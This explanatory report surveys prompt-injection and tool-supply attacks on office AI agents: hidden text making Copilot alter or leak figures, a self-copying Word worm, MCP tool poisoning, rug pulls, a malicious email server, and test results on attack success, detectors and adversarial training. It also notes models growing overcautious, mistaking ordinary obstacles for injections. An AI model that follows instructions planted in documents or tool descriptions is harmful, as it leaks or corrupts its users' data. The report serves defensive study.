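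PromptArmor then found almost the same weakness in Ramp's Sheets AI, which edited spreadsheets without asking the user for approval. *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes an attack that again used an outside table of growth statistics to obtain figures from a confidential financial model. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026 and had to follow up twice. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March, explained that the report had arrived while it was changing disclosure programmes, and said on 16 March that it had fixed the problem.

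As a normal part of the job, the purchasing manager copies a supplier's table into a workbook of the company's own costs. This puts the hostile text next to the confidential figures, and the manager then asks the agent to read both, so the attack doesn't require a stranger to get an email into the right search results.

### Reports with altered figures

An attacker can also do harm without receiving any data. On 28 July 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that instructions in one document could make Copilot for Word change another. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that attackers have compromised. The employee uses the analysis as a source for a financial report, and Copilot alters the company's internal figures while drafting it. The attack could halve those figures, according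 to *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026).

The attacker in this example has no access to the company's files. Copilot makes the change using the employee's edit permissions, and the employee saves and shares the report as usual.

Someone who knows the business may notice that a total has been halved. Smaller changes would be harder to catch, and a colleague who receives the report is less likely than its author to notice them. Måløy advises people to treat outside documents as untrusted when using them with Copilot, look through source documents first, and check the finished report before sharing it. Checking the report is probably the most useful step, because a reader can compare its figures with their source but may not be able to see hidden instructions.

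### Instructions that copy themselves

The instructions in Måløy's test also made Copilot copy them into the finished report. If a colleague later used that report as a source, Copilot could follow the instructions again, alter the next report and copy them into it, even without the original document. After the first copy, the hostile text came from a trusted colleague's file inside the company.

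Måløy calls this an AI worm, after the older programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. In *AI Worming through Word*, Willison (2026) wrote that it was the first hidden text he had seen that copied itself by design. Måløy credits Morris II, an earlier research project in which prompts spread between email assistants, and claims only that his is among the first to spread through documents in a mainstream office suite.

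The Word attack should spread much more slowly than Melissa, which mailed itself to 50 people as soon as somebody opened it. Each time, a person has to choose an infected report as source material, and Copilot has to follow the hidden instructions and copy them into the new document. Suppose people use each infected report as a source for three later ones. If Copilot copies the instructions 40% of the time, each infected report produces 1.2 more on average, and the number grows. At 30% it produces 0.9, and the outbreak eventually dies out. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a modest improvement in the model could stop an outbreak even if every infected document remained dangerous. Companies that reuse last quarter's report as a template would be at greater risk than those that start afresh.

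Microsoft has struggled to fix the problem. Måløy reported it on 6 March 2026 with videos and the exact prompts, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. Microsoft first tried to fix it with a new editing feature, released on 3 April, which blocked Måløy's original wording. On 9 April he got the attack to work again with a different task, manipulating financial figures. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy reproduced the whole attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6.

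By then Måløy had extended the agreed 90 days of secrecy twice, to 144 days. He published a general description without the prompts, arguing that companies couldn't protect themselves from a danger they didn't know about. The attack still worked then with all of Microsoft's mitigations in place, and he wrote that no robust mitigation existed for the broader class of attacks. It is unclear whether Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. Even a partial weakness matters because Copilot has 30 million paid seats, according to Constantin.

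### Software bugs and errors of judgement

Copilot for Word is supposed to read source documents, write figures and copy passages, but in the Word attack it followed the wrong person's instructions. This is harder to fix than an ordinary software bug, which developers can usually correct for good once they find the code that lets the program do something they meant to prevent. Microsoft can make Copilot less likely to follow the wrong person's instructions by using a better model, but there is no faulty line of code to repair.

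An Excel flaw that Microsoft (2026) published on 10 March under the public identifier CVE-2026-26144 was closer to the other extreme. It was a cross-site scripting bug, a familiar kind in which a program puts outside input into web content without making it safe, but its consequence was new. Microsoft warned that an attacker could cause Copilot's Agent mode, which carries out tasks in Excel, to send data out with no click from the user. Microsoft credited an anonymous reporter and did not explain where the hostile content would come from or whether the model would have to misjudge anything. Customers had to install a normal security update to fix the flaw.

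The official ratings of this flaw differ. Microsoft rated it critical on its own scale and 7.5 out of 10, or "high", on the standard industry scale. Its score in the US National Vulnerability Database is 4.7, or "medium". GCVE's *Microsoft Excel Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, lists both scores. Microsoft's score is based on an attack that needs nothing from the user and could expose a great deal of confidential data, while the US database's score is based on one that needs some user action and would expose little.

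The lower score looks like the usual one for cross-site scripting, where the victim normally has to open a page. The flaw's one-sentence public summary doesn't mention Copilot, so the US analysts may have scored the bug without considering the agent. If so, much of the difference between 7.5 and 4.7 comes from the danger that the agent adds. Companies that use Agent mode should probably go by Microsoft's score.

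Most of the attacks on Copilot combine the two kinds of failure. In EchoLeak, the model misjudged an email, and faulty filters then let the data out. SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, combined a prompt injection with two conventional web bugs in Copilot's enterprise search, and started with a link instead of a document. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that one click on a genuine microsoft.com address could have exposed the victim's emails, calendar and files.

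Vendors fix conventional software flaws first because they can test whether the fix works. Once Microsoft has closed a gap in its image filter, that gap stays closed however the next email is worded. Such a fix ended EchoLeak, but the model can still be misled, and an attacker may exploit that weakness again through the next feature that can reach the outside world, as happened with ReLeak. The software that connects an agent to its tools can also have conventional bugs, which may let an attacker in without misleading the model.

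### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers found all of these flaws except the one in Excel, which was reported to Microsoft anonymously, and none came to light because a company had lost data. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because it worked on a product in commercial use, not because criminals used it. Cato knows of no attackers who have used ReLeak. Microsoft listed no exploitation of the Excel flaw and considered it unlikely. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded none, but it made that assessment only a day after the flaw became public. In late October, GCVE's entry for the flaw included a statistical forecast that put the chance of exploitation at about 1.3%.

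Many of the researchers have a commercial interest in publicizing attacks. PromptArmor monitors the AI products that companies buy, and Cato, Rubrik and Varonis sell security. These companies choose which products to test and publish the attacks that succeed, so their reports may overstate how common the danger is. There is much less reason to doubt that the attacks worked, because the vendors' responses largely support the reports. Microsoft confirmed Måløy's findings and issued fixes for EchoLeak and ReLeak, and Ramp and Anthropic both changed their products after PromptArmor's reports.

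A successful demonstration doesn't show how often an attack would work on other mailboxes, which only repeated trials can measure. The cases also involve only assistants that vendors built into office products, not agents that operate Outlook through COM or with the mouse. Such an agent would have the same difficulty telling the manager's instructions from a supplier's, and would often have more tools to carry out the wrong ones.

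The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because a company might never learn what had happened. Copilot could leave the hostile email out of the sources it listed, and Claude accidentally hid a leak. On the other hand, criminals who can still get a password with a fake login page have little need for a method that works only when a model makes a mistake.

Criminals hijacked an AI tool in one very large theft. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of the tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own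 AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the use of Binance's own AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

The hijacking shows that well-resourced thieves now consider a company's AI tools worth attacking. A purchasing manager's agent, with a mailbox and a folder of supplier accounts, could be worth attacking too. But the theft is a criminal counterpart to EchoLeak only if the hackers took over the tool through text it read, and the tool is comparable to an office agent only if it could reach an employee's mail or files. The hijacking alone doesn't establish either condition.

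## How can the connecting software itself be the weak point?

An attacker can sometimes exploit the MCP servers and extensions that link an agent to Word, Excel or Outlook without misleading the model. Local ones typically run with all of the user's permissions. Some offer tools far more powerful than the job requires, many contain ordinary programming mistakes, and at least one was malicious. Any server or extension can also influence the agent through the descriptions of its tools, which the model may follow as instructions.

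### Tools that can do anything

The purchasing manager could connect an agent to Excel through OfficeMCP, the COM server with a tool that runs any Python code the model writes. On PyPI, its developers call the tool one of the wonderful parts of OfficeMCP, but warn that they don't limit what the code can do, can't guarantee that the model will "not do something bad to your computer", and accept no responsibility.

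OfficeMCP's tool for checking whether a file exists looks only in OfficeMCP's own work folder. But OfficeMCP also has a tool for running arbitrary Python code, which can reach almost anything the manager can, including files outside that folder. An attacker therefore doesn't need to find a bug, and one misleading sentence in the price list could be enough to get the agent to run harmful code. Rehberger's COM server, by contrast, has an allow list.

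Tools that directly change something outside the conversation also account for a growing share of tool use. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 public MCP tools in which that share rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Ordinary bugs in local software

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) disclosed AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, its own research prototype for building and trying out agents. A developer might build an agent that summarises web pages and run it on the same computer as AutoGen Studio. If the agent opened a hostile page, the page could start any program on that computer under the developer's account. The attack combined three weaknesses:

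- AutoGen Studio trusted connections from its own computer. The agent's browser ran on that computer too, so a page it opened passed the check.
- The part of AutoGen Studio that handled MCP connections never asked for a login, even if the developer had turned on logins for the rest of the program.
- That same part started whatever program the connection specified, without checking that it was an MCP server.

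The attack only required the model to open the page, which was part of its task. It worked even if the model didn't follow any instructions there. Microsoft says its injection filter might catch an attempt to steer the agent to a hostile page, but can't stop the page's own code from running.

The developers fixed the problem before it reached a stable release. Microsoft said the affected code had never been in a PyPI release, but The Hacker News (2026) found it in two pre-release builds there. The ordinary installation command didn't install those builds, so probably not many people were exposed.

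Office servers can also wrongly treat local connections as safe. OfficeMCP's recommended setup, for example, has the server listen at an address on the user's own computer so that several AI applications can share it. If such a server doesn't check who is connecting, any program that can reach the address can use its tools.

In 2025 the security company Koi found a simpler kind of bug in three of Claude's desktop extensions, which are MCP servers packaged for one-click installation. Anthropic had written and promoted all three, which were for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes and together had more than 350,000 downloads. Each extension put text from the model into AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac programs, without keeping the text separate from commands. A web page that Claude read while answering an ordinary question could therefore have led it to run an attacker's commands on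 the user's Mac, exposing passwords and access keys.

This is much the same mistake as SQL injection, and the remedy is similarly old. Koi reported the bugs on 3 July 2025. Anthropic confirmed them as high severity, at 8.9 out of 10, and by 28 August had released a full fix that made the extensions treat the text purely as text. The same bug in a browser extension would have done less damage, because Chrome runs its extensions in a sandbox, while these desktop extensions had the user's full permissions.

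Poor checks on file locations are another common fault. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two flaws in Anthropic's Git server, which lets agents record changes to a software project. Through either flaw, an agent could read files outside the project, such as private keys. Anthropic has fixed both. A user could have approved the tool calls without suspecting anything, because recording a file sounds harmless, and the approval did not limit which files the server could open. An Office server that limits agents to one folder, as OfficeAgent can, depends on the same kind of check.

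### An email server that copied every message

The developer of a server can also be the attacker. The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial service. It was distributed on npm, a public repository of JavaScript software, and worked properly for 15 versions. Then, on 17 September 2025, its developer released a version with one extra line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

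Koi discovered the change and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Postmark confirmed that an impostor had published the package and that the new version secretly copied emails. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the package as malicious starting with the same version.

The extent of the damage is much less certain. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm. Download counts usually include automated copies and repeat installations, and only the last version leaked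 anything, so the true number of victims was probably well below 300.

If the manager had sent the cost report through this server, the finance team would have received it as usual, but the attacker would have received a copy too. The agent's request wouldn't have mentioned the extra copy, and the server would have replied with a normal success message, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have seen no sign of it. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without explanation. That didn't remove it from computers where it was already installed, so users had to uninstall it themselves and change any passwords they had sent by email.

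A malicious server may be able to do harm without the user installing it. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) cites a bug in mcp-remote, a widely used library for connecting to remote MCP servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the computer that connected to it.

### Tool descriptions that redirect the agent

A host application normally gives the model the full description of every connected tool, while the user may see only a name and a short summary. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed how an attacker could exploit this difference, and named the attack tool poisoning. The researchers connected the programming agent Cursor to a server that offered a simple tool for adding numbers. Instructions in the tool's description led the agent to send the server a private key and a settings file of a kind that often contains logins for other servers. Cursor asked the user to confirm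 the call, but its dialog didn't show the key.

In a second test, the researchers also connected a trusted email server. The adding tool's description led the agent to use that server's email tool to send every message to the researchers' address, even when the user had specified another recipient. The agent didn't have to use the adding tool for this to happen.

The manager might install a currency converter because some of the supplier's prices are in euros. Instructions hidden in the converter's description could lead the agent to send the finance team's report to someone else, even if the email server works correctly and the manager never converts a price. The conversation would show only a call to the trusted email tool. Invariant Labs ran its tests in April 2025, so they don't show how often current models would follow such instructions.

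A server's owner can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the server. Researchers call this a rug pull. Microsoft (2026) describes how it could happen to a finance team whose agent handles invoices. The team approves an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. Later, somebody changes the tool's description, and the agent, acting within its permissions, begins attaching a summary of unpaid invoices to its routine checks. The server passes the summary to an attacker, while the analyst receives a normal answer.

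Microsoft says the scenario reflects techniques observed in 2026 but doesn't identify an affected organisation. It recommends reviewing a changed description as carefully as a change to the agent's own instructions. That is sensible, but the PowerPoint server's full set of tool descriptions is roughly as long as a novel, so a reviewer would need software that shows only what has changed.

### Servers that are dangerous only together

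Suppose the manager's agent has one server that only reads files and another that only sends email. With the file server alone, a hostile sentence in the price list could lead the agent to open last year's costs, but it would have no tool for sending them. With the email server alone, the agent could write to anyone but couldn't open the cost workbook. With both, the same sentence could lead it to read the costs and email them to a stranger. Neither server has a bug or access to the other's data, but the model can pass data from one to the other.

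Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how many tools could bring in outside content, read private data or send data out, the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public lists. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions, an automated system ran the likely ones in an AI application, and three people checked the results.

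Zhao and colleagues found that 370 servers, or 27.2%, had at least one such tool, but only two had all three capabilities. A reviewer who checked servers one by one would find very few that could carry out the whole theft. But based on the published counts, there are about 1.9 million ways to choose one server for each capability. The researchers built ten combinations, and nine leaked data in tests. Having such a tool doesn't make a server faulty, since an email server that sends email is working correctly.

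Combining extensions can also let an attacker run programs. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which researchers put plain instructions in a Google Calendar event and asked Claude to check the calendar and "take care of it". Claude passed the instructions to another extension that could run commands, which downloaded and ran the researchers' code. LayerX gave the problem the maximum severity score of 10 and said Anthropic had decided not to fix it.

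*Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that the flaw directly led to harm, but LayerX describes only its own demonstration. The attack required the user to have an extension that could run commands and to make a very vague request, though people do make such requests. No single extension was at fault, so a fix would require Anthropic to restrict what Claude can do with a powerful tool after reading something an outsider wrote.

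### How common the flaws are

Several 2026 surveys looked for actual flaws in MCP servers. Huang and colleagues tested local servers, while Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers on the internet. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) and *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected flaws that others had already reported.

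| Survey | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 4,292 open-source local servers, from a catalogue of 21,097 listings | AI-assisted scan of the code for poor file checks, then trial attacks on selected tools | 2,818 servers flagged, 150 cases confirmed |
| Padilla | 414 internet-facing servers, July 2026 | Automated tests on the live servers, with manual review of strong findings | 68 flaws worth reporting; 380 servers without OAuth, a standard login system |
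| *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* | 119 public vulnerability records | Three rounds of filtering to remove unrelated records | 24 confirmed MCP flaws, most of them high or critical severity |
| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | 116 public vulnerability records, plus security reports from 100 GitHub projects | Keyword searches and manual selection | 53 flaws in 45 servers |

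Huang and colleagues' scan flagged 2,818 servers, about two-thirds of the total, but a flag means only that the code looks suspicious. The 150 confirmed cases are stronger evidence, because in most of them the researchers planted a fake secret outside the area the tool was meant to access and got the tool to return it. Dividing 150 by the number of servers wouldn't give a meaningful rate, though, because they tested only selected candidates and one server can account for several cases. In most of the suspicious places, the scan found a check that an attacker might get around, so many developers had evidently considered the problem but not solved it.

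Padilla found that 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth, but that figure also overstates how many were unprotected, since some used another kind of key. In one scan, though, nearly a quarter of servers (106 of 464) offered tools without requiring any credential. Three days later, 193 of the 464 were gone. Many were probably experiments that nobody meant to maintain.

These surveys reveal little about the servers that control Office on Windows. Padilla excluded servers that run locally. Huang and colleagues ran their trial attacks on macOS, where COM servers don't run, and looked mainly for tools that disclose files, so their results don't measure how many tools could let an attacker alter a workbook. The small number of published flaws isn't very reassuring, because it depends on how many people have looked for them.

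### What registries, signatures and reviews check

A registry is a public list from which people choose MCP servers. The official MCP Registry checks that publishers control the name they use, such as a GitHub account or web domain. It also checks that they own the software package they list, according to a copy of its rules published by Glama (2026). It leaves scanning the servers' code to others. Its *Moderation Policy* describes the registry as "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers.

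The name check should stop an impostor from listing a server under Postmark's web domain. But the developer of postmark-mcp controlled his own npm package and, according to Koi, used his real name. He could presumably have listed the server under his own GitHub account, and a hurried user might not have noticed that it wasn't Postmark's.

A digital signature shows who published a piece of software and that nobody has altered it since. The same developer could have signed the version that copied emails. Signing is more useful afterwards, because it lets an operating system block software from a publisher who has turned out to be dishonest. Microsoft's 2025 plans for a Windows registry also required a server's tool definitions to stay fixed while it runs, although a new release could still change them.

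Users can protect themselves from bad updates by pinning, which means staying on a version that someone has reviewed. Invariant Labs recommends that host applications also compare a digital fingerprint of each tool description with the approved one, since MCP has no such check built in. Anyone who had stayed on the 15th version of postmark-mcp would have been safe. However, pinning can also block fixes. Anyone who had pinned Claude's Chrome extension in summer 2025 would have kept a serious bug after Anthropic fixed it. Pinning therefore works only if somebody reviews updates promptly, and it can't stop changes to the code of a server that runs on someone else's computer.

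A careful code review could have found the extra email recipient in postmark-mcp or the missing file check in the Git server. Code review is much less likely to catch a dangerous combination of servers, because the manager chooses which ones to connect after the reviews are over. The email server's reviewer could not have known that the same agent would also connect to a server that can open the cost workbook.

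## How often do attacks succeed in controlled tests?

In tests published in 2026, attackers hijacked the agent in from 0% to more than 90% of cases. The rate depends on the model, how many tries the attacker gets and what the testers count as a success. For example, about 3% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in OpenAI's own tests, compared with 38.5% in a university test where the model operated a desktop through the screen.

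### How researchers stage an attack

To measure attacks without hurting anyone, researchers build an imitation office and attack it themselves. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, built theirs on OSWorld's virtual Linux desktop, with Thunderbird for email. They added private copies of a discussion forum, a file-sharing site, a chat service and a site for software projects. Each case goes roughly like this:

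1. The researchers plant hostile text where the agent is likely to read it, such as in an email or a forum post.
2. They give the agent an innocent task, such as sending a sales report to a colleague.
3. The agent works from screenshots until it finishes, gives up or reaches 50 steps.
4. A script inspects the computer and the websites to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.
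5. The researchers restore everything to its original state before the next case.

The secrets are fake and the "attacker's" servers belong to the researchers, so a successful attack harms nobody.

The script needs to check both whether the agent completed its task and whether the attack succeeded, because both can happen in the same run. An agent could send the finance team a perfect report and also send last year's costs to a stranger. An agent that does nothing would resist every attack, so a low attack success rate is useful only if the agent still completes its tasks.

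The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, but testers apply this definition differently. Seip and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the script finds that the goal was achieved. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Invisible Ink Threats*, count it as soon as the agent tries, because an agent that fails only through lack of skill is still unsafe. They also start the agent on the page that contains the hostile text. This measures the model's judgement well, but it gives a higher rate than a test in which the agent might never reach that page.

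### One attempt and a hundred attempts

If an attack has a 2% chance of working each time, the attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about an 87% chance in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98^100). Someone impersonating a supplier can send ten emails almost as easily as one, so the success rate for a single attempt can make an agent look much safer than it is.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't. According to VentureBeat, the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% after 20 attempts, but it was only 78.6% after 200. Attacks probably succeeded easily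 in some situations and hardly ever in others, where repeating them achieves little. Testers therefore have to make all 200 attempts to find the chance of success over 200, because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. A company that saw only that result would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the model is when it controls a desktop.

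### The benchmarks of 2025

The best-known early tests of attacks on desktop agents are OS-Harm and RedTeamCUA, both from 2025. OS-Harm added three kinds of task to OSWorld, covering harmful requests from users, hostile text planted by outsiders, and agents that misbehave on their own. RedTeamCUA combined a virtual desktop with copies of websites, so that text on a web page could lead the agent to damage files on the computer.

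Vendors have since replaced the models that these benchmarks first tested, so the original scores are out of date. RedTeamCUA's tasks and its practice of starting tests with the agent already at the hostile text are still in use. Zhang and colleagues object that many of its attacks, such as deleting important files, would not benefit a real attacker and would alarm any user whom the agent asked for permission. This is a fair criticism if the attacks are meant to predict real crime, but a model that deletes files because of instructions on a web page has still failed the test.

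### Lookalike senders and substituted details

Seip and colleagues used 185 attack cases in 2026. In 42, the agent could ignore the hostile text and still do its job. In another 65, adapted from RedTeamCUA, the hostile text was mixed with instructions the agent needed. The remaining 78 were subtler, because the attacker only replaced one detail of the job with another of the same kind. Of these, 28 took place in Thunderbird, where the false detail was a sender or recipient whose address resembled a colleague's.

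The purchasing manager could easily face this last kind of attack. For example, a message from an address one letter away from the supplier's might contain a price list or ask for a copy of the report. Nothing in it would look like an instruction to an AI system, and the manager wanted the agent to handle the supplier's mail.

An unprotected agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna carried out the attacker's goal in 7.1% of the cases where it could ignore the hostile text, and in 38.5% of each of the other two groups. With Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller Chinese model, the rates for the same three groups were 4.8%, 46.2% and 43.6%. These figures don't show which model is safer, because Qwen ran each case three times and was counted as failing if any run went wrong, while Luna ran each case only once.

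The researchers then chose ten cases they considered hard and ran them on two Claude models with Anthropic's standard safeguards switched on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten innocent tasks. Two attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Both involved an email from a lookalike sender, and the model sent the sales report to the impostor. The Opus 5 result is encouraging, but ten cases are very few. Even if attacks on the model succeeded 26% of the time, all ten would still fail about one time in 20.

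### Requests that look harmless

Zhang and colleagues suspected that models had learned to refuse dramatic requests but would overlook modest ones, such as subscribing to a post or installing an unneeded program. They paired innocent tasks with hostile goals in 111 combinations and wrote four versions of each, for 444 cases. The goals ranged from trivial actions on a website to leaking files with passwords. The hostile text appeared on copies of a forum, a file-sharing site and a workplace chat service.

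The tests covered seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the user's instruction stated only a general aim, the attack success rate ranged from 51.8% for GPT-5.1 to 90.5% for Gemini. When the user also prescribed the procedure, the rate fell for every model, to between 36.9% and 73.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest drop, from 75.2% to 45.5%. The purchasing manager could therefore gain some protection by telling the agent which file to read, which column to update and who should receive the report, instead of asking it to "deal with the new prices".

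Detailed instructions helped less in the chat service, where another AI model played the attacker and could keep up a conversation. In one group of chat cases that involved sending files, every attack on GPT-5 mini succeeded with either kind of instruction.

Attacks that involved downloading or sending something succeeded more than 60% of the time, about twice as often as those that involved posting or browsing. The weaker models seldom attempted the posting tasks, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of ability. Better models could follow the attacker's reasoning and carry out instructions that took several steps. GPT-5.1 was an exception because it was capable but nearly immune to these attacks, so more capable models aren't necessarily more vulnerable.

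In another test, four of the models could ask a user before doing something suspicious. A language model played a user without technical knowledge. The attack success rate rose in all eight comparisons, by 7.8 percentage points on average, because the simulated user usually approved the request and the agent then went ahead. Three real people without expertise approved between 68.5% and 77.1% of the same requests, so the simulation seems fair.

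The increase is less certain. Most of the percentages fit a sample of 33 cases, so the smallest increases, of about three points, could each come from one case. The researchers also deliberately chose combinations where attacks had been comparatively ineffective, and attacks on some of those would probably have succeeded more often in a second test anyway. But the results give no sign that asking an inexperienced user stopped attacks of this kind.

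All of these models have newer successors, and the rates are high partly because they count attempts. They are best used to compare conditions, not to estimate the rate for an agent bought today.

### What the vendors report

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish much lower figures for their own models. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
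| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 129 browser scenarios | Not comparable | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan, a security company | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (August 2026) | Hostile text in material that agents read | Average over attempts | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |
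| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (October 2026) | Hostile text in material that agents read | Average over attempts | 2.87% and 4.20% |

The Decoder reported the figures for Opus 5 from the model's system card. Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, scored 5.5% on the Gray Swan test. A rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts is far better than 2.0% per attempt, which would grow to about 26% over 15 independent attempts.

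Claude Fable 5 scored 2.8% on the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes Fable 5 as the more capable model overall, so the most capable model isn't necessarily the most resistant, although the 0.8-point gap is small.

The GPT-5.6 figures are from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Attacks that a user typed directly succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time, so text hidden in a file or email was about 75 times as effective. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news article about the October system card. The table shows the percentage that succeeded. If the August and October tests were the same, Sol improved and Luna got slightly worse.

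The companies can't be ranked by this table because Anthropic's browser test, Gray Swan's general test and OpenAI's averages use different tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts. OpenAI's attacks also come from its own automated attacker, and Anthropic chose which outside test to highlight. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did worst in the study by Zhang and colleagues, at 90.5%, but that figure isn't comparable either, because the study counted attempts and started the agent at the hostile text.

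Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely between tests. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 2.94% of the time in OpenAI's tests and 38.5% of the time in two of the three groups of tests that Seip and colleagues ran. Their tests involved only screen control, and many of the tasks required the agent to take advice from a web page. OpenAI's figure is an average over several kinds of agent environment. Both figures are valid, but the higher one is more relevant to someone who plans to let an agent control a desktop.

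In the table, only the figures for Opus 4.6 cover graphical interfaces in general, and that model is now ten months old. The zero for Opus 5 covers browsers and suggests that Anthropic has made great progress with untrusted web pages, but an office agent also reads attachments, spreadsheets and calendar entries. Anthropic and OpenAI both released newer models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

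### Training a model to resist

Vendors have achieved much of this progress by training models on attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) introduced an AI model built to find attacks that work, so that OpenAI can train other models to withstand them. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which AI models improve by competing with each other. The company needed a stronger attacker because its latest models did so well on the usual tests that it could learn little from those tests.

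OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to test the GPT-6 models, so their scores may partly reflect training against its particular methods. A criminal using different methods could succeed more often than GPT-Red, although nobody has shown by how much.

Training a model to resist attacks seems to interfere little with its useful work, since Opus 5 completed all ten of its tasks. But the training could make a model overcautious. 鲍 reports that OpenAI found its new models sometimes mistook an ordinary obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. An office agent that made the same mistake might ignore a supplier's genuine note about a delivery surcharge.

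Training also can't rule out a successful attack. A very low success rate may be good enough for most office work, but it is harder to accept when a single successful attack could expose the whole payroll.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, usually another model, that looks for signs of an attack and can raise an alarm or stop the agent. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4.6 reduced an attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

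Many detectors examine one message at a time, but each step of an attack can look harmless on its own, such as opening a cost workbook or sending an email. In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to judge the complete record of a job instead. They collected 110 research papers about attacks, used an automated system to turn the ideas into 7,308 practice tasks, and ran such tasks on OpenClaw, an agent that works with files, commands and the web. They labelled each run as safe or unsafe, trained three detectors on the results, and used the detectors' mistakes to decide what to add next.

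Feng and colleagues then tested the detectors on a separate benchmark of harmful agent behaviour. When the agent ran on GPT-5.5, ready-made detectors caught an average of 20.17% of the unsafe runs, while the BraveGuard detectors caught 90.94%. Average accuracy, the share of all runs that a detector judged correctly, rose from 38.79% to 82.38%.

The improvement in catching unsafe runs is large, but the accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks. About 74% of the runs in this test were unsafe, so a detector that always raised the alarm would have been 74% accurate. The published figures for one of the three BraveGuard detectors imply that it also flagged about 38% of the safe runs. Ordinary office jobs would probably cause fewer false alarms than this benchmark, which is full of hazardous tasks, but Feng and colleagues didn't measure that. Even if only 5% of ordinary jobs caused false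 alarms, a department that gave its agents 200 such jobs a week would have to investigate ten.

The detectors were also worse at recognising data theft than most other kinds of harm, which is a drawback for office use. They judged finished runs. A company could use one to monitor an agent as it works, but if the detector needs the whole record for a reliable result, the agent will already have sent any email containing stolen data.

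On a second benchmark, where the records had a different format, the one BraveGuard detector tested still caught 95.2% of the unsafe runs. AgentDoG, an existing detector which had been trained on records in that format, did slightly better overall. A company should therefore test a detector on records from its own agent before relying on it.

### Fixing the plan before reading

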